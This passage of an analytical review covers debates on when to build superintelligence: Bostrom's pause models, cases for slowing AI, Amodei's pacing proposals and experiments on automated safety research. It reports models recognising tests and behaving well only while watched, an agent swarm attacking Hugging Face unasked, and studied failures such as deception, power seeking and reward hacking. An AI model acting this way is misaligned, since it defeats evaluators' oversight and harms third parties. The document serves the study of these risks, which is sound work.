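The recommended pauses depend closely on how long Bostrom assumes the fast progress lasts. The 3.6-month pause is exactly as long as the fastest stage (0.3 years), and the 1.3-year pause is as long as the two fast stages together. Across all eight scenarios, nearly three-quarters of the pauses end just as safety research slows down in his model. He describes the stages as plausible, with the first taking "perhaps weeks to months", but has no measurements to base them on. The pause would probably be much longer if the burst of progress took three years, and there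 would be little reason to hurry towards AGI if the burst never came.

In another model, decision-makers don't know how dangerous the system is and learn about it from tests. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe has a 30% chance of failing each test. In the scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another scenario it shortens the pause by two years, because good results let people launch sooner. Bostrom stresses that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results affect what they do. The results must also be reliable. Bostrom told Gulan Media that advanced models were beginning to recognise tests and behave well during them. A dangerous system that did this would pass more often than the model allows.

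### When a pause does harm

Even where a perfect pause would help, Bostrom thinks a real one could do more harm than good. It might come too early, and people might then decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. A government might exempt national security, which would move the work into military projects with less public oversight. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, the unused computing power or methods (an "overhang") would allow a sudden jump in capabilities once the pause ended. Enforcement could require a system of control that outlasts its purpose, and a short moratorium could turn into a permanent ban.

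The danger of a pause depends on who carries it out. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which might be enough for a pause of 3.6 months but not for one of 1.3 years. A government moratorium could last longer, though it brings the risks of bureaucracy and militarisation. An international prohibition with proper inspections could avoid some of these risks, but it would be the most likely to become permanent because AI development could not continue anywhere else.

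He thinks a more limited agreement may be possible. If American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors could verify that their biggest AI centres were idle.

One reader on LessWrong objected that most of Bostrom's list describes pauses that fail. A successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and governments would lift it only when they agreed that it was safe to continue or that the risk was worth taking. Bostrom anticipates this reply in his section on pauses, where he asks what happens when the ideal policy can't be achieved. He gives no probabilities for any of the failures, so his list shows how a pause could backfire, but not that it usually would. He also says that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might do good, for instance by making governments more willing to fund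 safety research as an alternative. He says the analysis doesn't, on its own, support any particular policy.

### The missing future generations

The main criticism of the paper is that it gives no weight to people not yet born. The user habryka, commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, compared its viewpoint to that of someone who doesn't want to die and doesn't mind killing others to avoid it. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

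Bostrom replied that the subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states the restriction, and that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", a way of handling moral uncertainty that gives different ethical theories influence, like parties in a legislature. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the current population, and they leave large debts behind.

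Habryka agreed that governments care less about future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a happy life. His point is strong, because a politician who is willing to leave debts to future generations may still think it a catastrophe if those generations never exist.

Another reader calculated that even a small concern for future generations, which Bostrom's calculation omits, can lengthen the delay from months to a decade. He took the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, in which launching after eight months gives people an average of 1,120 more years of life. He then supposed, arbitrarily, that they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations. They would wait 11 years before launching, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and could still expect 1,008 years. If they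 gave up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's table.

In 2003, Bostrom argued that from an impersonal viewpoint even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk. The difference between the generation or two he wanted in 2014 and the few months he often recommends in 2026 therefore comes partly from whose interests he counts. Few of today's adults would live to benefit from a wait of two generations. He wrote that he might never get round to analyzing timing from the impersonal viewpoint, so it is unclear how long he thinks people should wait, all things considered.

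### Other objections

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit complained that the paper also misrepresents living people, who he said want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. He objected that in the surgery comparison, a social planner decides about the operation and ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can have the final say and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. He said that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. This reply addresses which relatives might die first, but not the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom assigned to the analysis he had set aside.

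Kulveit also predicted that people would quote the conclusion without its conditions, and Bostrom agreed this was plausible. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark covered the paper on 16 February in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026), under a heading that began "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark didn't mention in the heading whose interests Bostrom was counting.

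A third reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the expected fraction of people killed. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could expect 1,400 years each would score higher in the first model than 40 years for everybody, because it gives slightly more life in total.

Bostrom replied that he meant the model to show only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not which risks are acceptable. The later models add some missing factors, such as the diminishing value of extra years. He also saw a moral difference between going out to kill people and allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers were the same.

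Several readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Medicine might slow ageing without it, and cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, might let people who are dying now wait for it. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay. In the paper he writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. In the discussion he said that progress on longevity had been slow and that very few people sign up for cryonics. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medicine, which he took as another reason to pause late.

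The user cousin_it raised a possibility that the models leave out. A few powerful people might get superintelligence to obey them and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Another reader suggested that Bostrom had excluded such fates because he considered them arcane, and a third objected that fates worse than death happen every day. In Bostrom's formulas the worst outcome is death, which counts as zero further years of life. Including fates worse than death would make waiting more attractive if the extra time made them less likely.

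## The case for slowing AI development

Slowing AI development would give safety research more time, no matter how hard the control problem is or who works on it. The research itself may be hard to speed up if some steps have to be done in order. The main objection to this case is Bostrom's claim that nobody can slow capabilities by much. Supporters of slowing think many people who worry about AI accepted this claim too easily.

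### Two standards of difficulty

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI were judging two difficult projects by different standards. In her account, they had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine. When this proved hard and others suggested not building the dangerous machine, they dismissed the idea because it would mean coordinating too many people. Grace tentatively supported slowing AI. She didn't claim it would be easy, but argued that it might be no harder than designing a safe machine with the power to take over the world before anyone built a dangerous one.

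She uses "slowing down" to mean any of three things: slower AI progress overall, for instance because funding fell; a shift of people and money from riskier projects to safer ones; or a halt to one kind of work until researchers are confident it is safe. Bostrom's doubts were about the first and mostly don't apply to the other two.

Grace suspects that people treat any force greater than zero as unlimited. They treat a temporary delay as no delay and a regulation that would miss some projects as worthless. They also assume that the economic pull towards AI is irresistible, although it is finite, like any other incentive. She gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

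Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back, so the example counts against the idea that a valuable technology always gets built as soon as it can be. It is weaker evidence about AI, because large companies already earn money from AI and pay thousands of people to improve it. But a gap of eleven years might be enough time for safety research to catch up.

### Measures short of a worldwide ban

Most of the measures Grace lists for slowing AI are more ordinary than the terrorism or impossibly harmonious world agreement she says people tend to imagine. Researchers can decline to work on capabilities and try to persuade colleagues to do the same. Investors can move their money, and companies can publish less of the research that helps their rivals. Governments can restrict the production and sale of the chips needed for AI. Developers can agree in advance on what to do if a model develops a dangerous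 ability.

One of her precedents comes from nuclear physics in the 1940s, when the physicist Leo Szilard and others tried to keep their research from helping Germany. Some scientists sent papers to journals to establish that they had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication indefinitely. This might satisfy a researcher who cares mainly about recognition, but a company that holds back a product also loses revenue.

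Grace also points out that people can all refrain from something without a formal agreement. Hardly anyone eats sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to. If everyone believed that a certain kind of AI would probably kill them, developers would have the same sort of reason not to build it. Spreading accurate information would then achieve much of what a treaty would. She guesses that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would be enough for a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence.

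### Two technologies that people have held back

Grace lists about ten valuable technologies that she thinks have advanced far more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. The list shows that restraint is common, but she gives most of the cases only a line or two, which is too little to explain why restraint worked. Two of her cases are worth comparing with AI in cost, visibility and profit.

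The first is the genetic modification of humans. It might make countries more competitive, yet they barely pursue it. As far as Grace knows, they still have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Someone in China used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on babies and went to prison for it.

Its cost should make AI easier to restrain than human embryo editing. Training a leading AI model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, whereas a small laboratory can edit an embryo. It is less clear which is easier to detect. A data centre is harder to hide than a laboratory, but a company can use a better algorithm without telling anyone, while a scientist who wants credit for the first edited child has to announce it.

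The comparison is weakest on profit. A child with improved abilities would take about twenty years to contribute to the economy, and the clinic would receive little of the gain. A better AI model can bring in money within months. The case shows that very different countries can settle on similar limits without a treaty, but those limits cost existing businesses very little.

Biological weapons are a harder case, because governments had a military reason to develop them and could not rely on one another's good intentions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, recalls how badly one country broke the international convention against them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for many years, at many sites, and the convention had no effective means of verification that could have exposed it. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company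 that makes the Claude models, but he writes in a personal capacity.)

Cost did not stop a government that wanted a big weapons programme. Even a large programme stayed hidden, which is discouraging for AI because a team working on algorithms takes up much less space. Grace herself wonders whether countries gave the weapons up because they weren't very useful. The weapons also had no commercial market, so governments had to restrain only their own armed forces. An agreement on AI would have to restrain a profitable industry as well, though inspectors would have data centres to look for.

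Both cases show that technologies with economic and military value aren't always developed at full speed, though neither is a close precedent for stopping a technology that is already making companies rich.

### What to do about a rival who keeps going

Slowing down might mainly burden careful developers. Grace attributes one version of this objection to the blogger Scott Alexander, who worried that public criticism would discourage the most responsible AI companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first. Similarly, a slowdown that began in the United States might let another country take the lead.

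Grace's reply begins with a simple game. Two developers each choose whether to build an AI, and a developer who builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a developer who builds alone also takes ten units from the other, so building is always the better choice. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each side loses ten units. The table gives the first developer's expected result.

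| First developer | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Builds | −1 | −6 |

Each developer now does best by building if the other builds and holding back if the other holds back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Carlsmith describes a hypothetical one in which the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. Rushing lowers the risk by 10 points if the competitor is rushing, but raises it by 40 points if the competitor is not.

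Grace chose her numbers for simplicity, so it helps to see what happens when they change. Let q be the chance that building destroys everything, and L the loss if it does. A developer who builds while the rival holds back can expect

10(1 − q) − qL − 1

With L = 10, as in Grace's game, this is negative when q is above 45%. If extinction is ten times as bad (L = 100), it is negative when q is above about 8%. Mutual restraint can last whenever the risk exceeds that threshold. But if the rival is already building, joining in is the better choice until q reaches 90%, whatever the value of L. Between that threshold and 90%, either restraint or racing can last, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, so a confident forecast that the other side will race can help cause a race.

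This reasoning applies only to developers who believe in the danger. Carlsmith points out that someone who thinks the risk is negligible will rush forward whatever others do and would not want an agreement.

Grace also built a spreadsheet model in which a careful developer does best by going slowly even though its rival is racing. In one example, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing extinction and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety but benefits from half of the careful developer's safety work. Grace finds that the careful developer still does best by working only on safety, because this gets the rival halfway to full safety, even though it means giving up a 50% chance of finishing first. That result depends on the rival using the research, which a developer that ignores safety might not do.

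A government can ease the problem within its own country by applying the same rules to every company. Carlsmith would have developers submit a safety case, a detailed argument that the next step is safe, to a neutral body that could refuse permission. Regulators already demand something similar for commercial aircraft and nuclear power. Competitors would not need to share their secrets with one another, and the regulator would not need to build any AI itself. He is fairly optimistic about such a system within a country but much less so between countries, where no neutral government can act as regulator.

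### Why automated safety research still needs time

Carlsmith distinguishes three tools for developing AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to make systems behave as intended, and risk evaluation is the ability to judge how dangerous they are. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or steer development when the danger is too great. None of these can substitute for the others. Finding that a model is dangerous doesn't reduce the danger if the developer can't stop. A developer that can stop still needs progress on safety before it can safely start again.

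Carlsmith has high hopes for automated safety research, because human researchers are few and slow. He still thinks it needs to be combined with restraint on capabilities, since the amount of time matters even if AI systems do nearly all the work. In the earlier example, safety research needed 10 years and capabilities research needed 6. If automation made both ten times as fast, safety research would need one year and capabilities research about seven months. Safety research would still finish second, but by less than five months instead of four years. The slowdown needed to close that gap could then be short enough for a single developer with a small lead to carry out.

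He calls this kind of slowdown "burning a lead", and Bostrom considers such a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive. A developer can also drop out of the race and put its resources into safety research that others can use. Both have the advantage that nobody else has to agree. But a lead might be too short, and dropping out doesn't stop the developers who remain.

Carlsmith wants standards that developers must meet at each new level of capability, rather than one long pause after which everyone considers the problem solved and resumes the race. This requires a way to approve further development as well as forbid it, and enough computing power for safety researchers to keep working in the meantime.

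### How long a slowdown could hold

Controlling computing power is the best way to enforce an international slowdown. Production of the most advanced chips depends on very few companies, including ASML, which makes the manufacturing machines, and TSMC, which makes the chips. The data centres that use the chips are large and consume a lot of electricity, so inspectors could monitor them, and a country that suspected cheating would know where to look.

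Algorithms are much harder to monitor. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. The estimate's range is 5 to 14 months for each halving, so the project with a tenth of the computing power could take from 17 months to nearly four years.

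Progress might be slower during a real pause, because researchers need computing power for their experiments. But it might be faster if AI systems took over the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair amount longer, but he doubts that it could do so for decades. Watching every group that might be improving algorithms would take surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

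Better algorithms are also one source of the overhang that worries Bostrom. Suppose governments stop large training runs for two years, while the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability keeps halving every eight months. By the end of the pause, a data centre could train a model that would have required one eight times as large at the start, even without new chips. The first training run after the pause might then skip several generations of models that safety researchers could otherwise have studied.

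A pause could still help, though the objection is serious. The jump would take capabilities at most to about where they would have been without the pause, so dangerous AI need not arrive any earlier. The jump would do damage because it is sudden, and governments could reduce that damage by lifting the restrictions in steps and requiring safety checks at each step, as Carlsmith's standards would. He also suggests tightening limits on computing power as algorithms improve. In the example, a limit would have to fall to an eighth of its original level over two years.

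Grace takes seriously a related argument for going fast. If safety research is most useful once advanced systems exist, and developers can delay for only a limited time, they might do better to save the delay for then. Bostrom prefers a late pause for the same reason. Grace thinks delaying later could turn out better or worse than delaying now, and a later delay is possible only if someone has prepared the means to impose it.

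### The price of waiting

A slowdown also delays whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith compares the yearly fall in risk from AI with the other dangers people face while they wait. He puts the annual death rate at about 0.75% and considers the 2.5% in Bostrom's calculation too high. For humanity as a whole, he assumes a 0.1% chance each year of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He concludes that waiting is worthwhile, even if superintelligence would remove these dangers completely, as long as it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

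A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by two percentage points in the first year, which is comfortably enough to justify waiting. The annual drop shrinks to one point after about 7 years, and to 0.1 points only after about 28. Somebody who cares mainly about people now alive would therefore stop waiting much sooner than somebody who cares mainly about humanity's survival. Carlsmith, who gives future generations a lot of weight, thinks an idealised, well-coordinated world would hold back superintelligence for several years.

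He also warns supporters of restraint against asking for certainty. If the chance of some other catastrophe is 0.1% a year, it reaches almost 5% over fifty years. If the risk from AI were only 1%, waiting fifty years for proof of safety would add more risk than it removed, unless people found other ways to reduce those other dangers.

Part of the loss may be avoidable. Grace thinks narrow AI systems could help a great deal with medicine and longevity even if work on more general systems slowed down. Carlsmith agrees that narrow systems could provide some of the benefits, but suspects people would have to give up more than enthusiasts for this approach hope.

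Grace finds it hard to take seriously the fear that AI research would never restart after a halt. But one of her own examples gives that fear some support, because the halt it describes lasted decades before it ended. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people a year were dying of it worldwide.

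Carlsmith worries most about how a slowdown could shift power. An international agreement might put AI development into a single project, or depend on one country strong enough to make the others comply. Either could make it easier for a few people to seize control. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states. He would spread oversight across several independent bodies and give their powers an expiry date. Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, so this danger is a stronger objection to some forms of restraint than to slowing in general.

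### An international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further than Grace or Carlsmith. In their 2025 book, they call for a worldwide halt because they don't expect people at today's level of intelligence to solve the control problem in time. As Carlsmith describes their plan, people would use the halt to enhance human intelligence until researchers smarter than today's geniuses could take on the problem.

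In an earlier passage that Grace quotes, Yudkowsky explained why partial restraint would not satisfy him. He argued that suitable chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leading developers hold back, they only postpone the deadline. Removing it would require stopping progress in both hardware and software worldwide.

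Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Second World War to answer the objection that countries would never make the effort needed to halt AI. By their figures, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. This shows how much governments can do when they feel threatened. But those governments faced an enemy that was already invading countries, whereas a halt to AI would require rivals to act together against a danger that many people still doubt.

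Carlsmith doubts that human enhancement would be quick enough. Biological methods would probably take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop them, produce the enhanced people and then wait for those people to do the research. Copying human brains into computers might eventually produce faster researchers, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this, and speeding it up would probably need a lot of help from AI. The plan therefore needs a longer halt than Carlsmith thinks anyone could reliably enforce. Enhanced people might also seek power for themselves.

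He also rejects the advice to abandon safety research and campaign only for a ban. If a ban fails, the research might still save people, and if a limited slowdown succeeds, researchers will need something useful to do with the time. Yudkowsky and Soares would be right to rely entirely on a long halt only if they could be confident that nothing shorter would work.

### The proposals of 2026

The proposals that attracted wide support inside the AI industry in 2026 were much more modest. In July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that soon had 1,171 signatures. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In September, Amodei published his own plan. The table compares the proposals.

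| Proposal | What it involves | Who would act | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | An international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | The US government, with other countries | No method specified; the tools do not exist yet |
| Amodei's first step | Ongoing, employee-like access for outside evaluators | Every frontier developer, starting with Anthropic | Evaluators work inside the company and report incidents |
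| Amodei's second step | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democracies, with government help | The same evaluators verify the companies' commitments |
| Amodei's third step | Coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible | The US and other democracies | Verification remains a serious challenge |

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz points out that the employees' letter asked governments to prepare a way of coordinating later, but did not ask anyone to change speed now. He thinks this helped the letter gain support, since people could sign it without agreeing on how great the danger was or when to act. Several news reports, including Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described the letter more broadly as a call for a slowdown.

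The signatories accept a large part of Bostrom's argument. They write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Bostrom took this pressure as a reason to work on safety rather than on slowing down, but the signatories take it as a reason to create the means for everyone to slow down together. Creating those means would be sensible even for someone who thinks a slowdown will probably prove unnecessary.

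Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and said that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company they had not been asked to attack. He proposed that companies take enough time to make their models safe, while training and technical progress continued.

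Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of later models from the weak ones available then. He compares studying those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something relevant to study. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety work.

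Whether two extra years would be enough depends on how fast safety research can lower the risk. To halve the risk in that time, researchers would have to reduce it by about 29% a year. At 10% a year, they would remove only about a fifth of it. Governments might at least be able to enforce a two-year delay, since Carlsmith estimates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need slightly longer than that to catch up.

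The embedded evaluators are the most concrete part of the plan. Amodei suggests organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the evaluators to check whether a company follows the training and safety practices it claims to. They could expose a broken promise but could not make a company promise to go slowly enough, so he also wants common limits, some of which would be legally difficult without government support.

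Amodei's follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing the development of AI both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic's plan to raise the industry's standards by staying among the leaders pushes its rivals to go faster too. Amodei acknowledges that tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

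The least settled part of his plan is how to deal with China. The Indian Express reports that he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, so that it cannot overtake the United States during a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The restrictions would protect the lead that makes it easier for American companies to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to refuse to slow down with them.

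## The case for having AI systems do the safety research

When Bostrom counted about six people working full time on the control problem, the obvious way to speed up safety research was to hire more, but good researchers are scarce. A company with a model that can do a researcher's job could run thousands of copies day and night, if it had enough chips. Supporters of automated safety research hope this labour will let safety catch up even if few more people join the field.

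### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI adopted the idea as a plan in July 2023. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, with four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem, as Leike discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). To test its methods, OpenAI intended to deliberately train some misaligned models and confirm that its techniques caught them.

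OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that share. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team, less than a year into the plan.

The plan ended too early to test whether AI can do safety research, but it illustrates a weakness in the argument that AI will supply plentiful labour for that research. AI systems need computing power to do research, and a company could use the same chips for capabilities research, so safety gets only as much AI labour as the company chooses to give it.

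### Using each generation to make the next one safe

In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) argued that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. He worries about a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up capabilities research, which produces better AI systems, which speed it up further. If safety research still depends on people, it will probably run out of time. Carlsmith therefore wants a second loop, in which each generation of AI that people can use safely helps them make the next generation safe.

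Carlsmith worked out the details the following month in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His proposed milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike, meaning an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence on their own, they could therefore build an alignment MVP, and would probably finish sooner with its help. Even if they couldn't, they might still manage to build an alignment MVP.

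The plan depends on a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems can transform safety research but can't yet overpower humanity, given the precautions in place. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith sees a case for saving a limited slowdown for this stage. He doesn't assume that the sweet spot exists or that developers would stay in it for long. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of a developer that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to slow down at the last moment.

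### An experiment on ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a direct test of part of this plan. Kirchner works at Anthropic, as does Chen through its fellows programme. The team built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had them retrain small open-weight models that behaved badly in ten ways.

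| Failure | What the model does | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised to get past its training | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
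| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
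| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and shared the outcome with the other four. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on the test questions. A separate copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected methods that broke the rules.

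Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the score was the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

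The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each, their top-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all the audits by Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to make a model misbehave. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other tests, so the result depends on somebody having built several good benchmarks.

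#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 human researchers for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method closed more of the gap than the best human idea. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

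Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had one attempt and the agents had many. The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents could revise a method after seeing a result like that, and a person given the same chance might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. The agents' figure is also partly luck, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The strongest researchers at leading AI companies might have done better than these 28.

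Agents are still much cheaper than people, not counting the GPUs. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. A laboratory can have many ideas tried and scored for the price of one untested idea from a person.

The agents may not have needed human guidance either. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from, and they did about as well as in 30 runs without one. But the agents drew heavily on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were variations on one published approach. Removing the literature survey lowered their score on that failure from 29.4% to 20.7%, although this compared only one run with the survey and one without. The agents were very good at finding which known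 technique worked best and adjusting it, which is a large part of everyday research but does not produce new approaches.

#### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Carlsmith's plan requires AI systems to improve successors more capable than themselves. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the model's score on a Petri audit to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

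This result is the closest to the plan, but it should be read with the most caution. The agent was trying to raise its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%, whereas the main experiment used Petri as a separate test. The audit covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### The same model on open research questions

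Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each to an AI agent. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model fees and additional money for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed its work as they would a conference submission.

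One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them. It came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the study bears directly on safety work. The other question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike what it was built for.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Kirgis and colleagues also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

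They nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never made a serious fresh start. In the persona project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. In the other, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data, and when they failed it concluded that the model contained no signal that would reveal it, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

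Both agents could ask another AI to review their work. It never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the same flaws as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same failures, though that agent found a better dataset. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

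Together, the studies suggest that Claude Opus 4.8 could do a lot of safety research when somebody had already decided what counted as success. In the first study, the agents received a score after each attempt, so they could see whether they were getting closer. In the second, they had to judge for themselves what evidence would answer the question, and did so badly even when given critical reviews.

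### If capabilities research speeds up just as much

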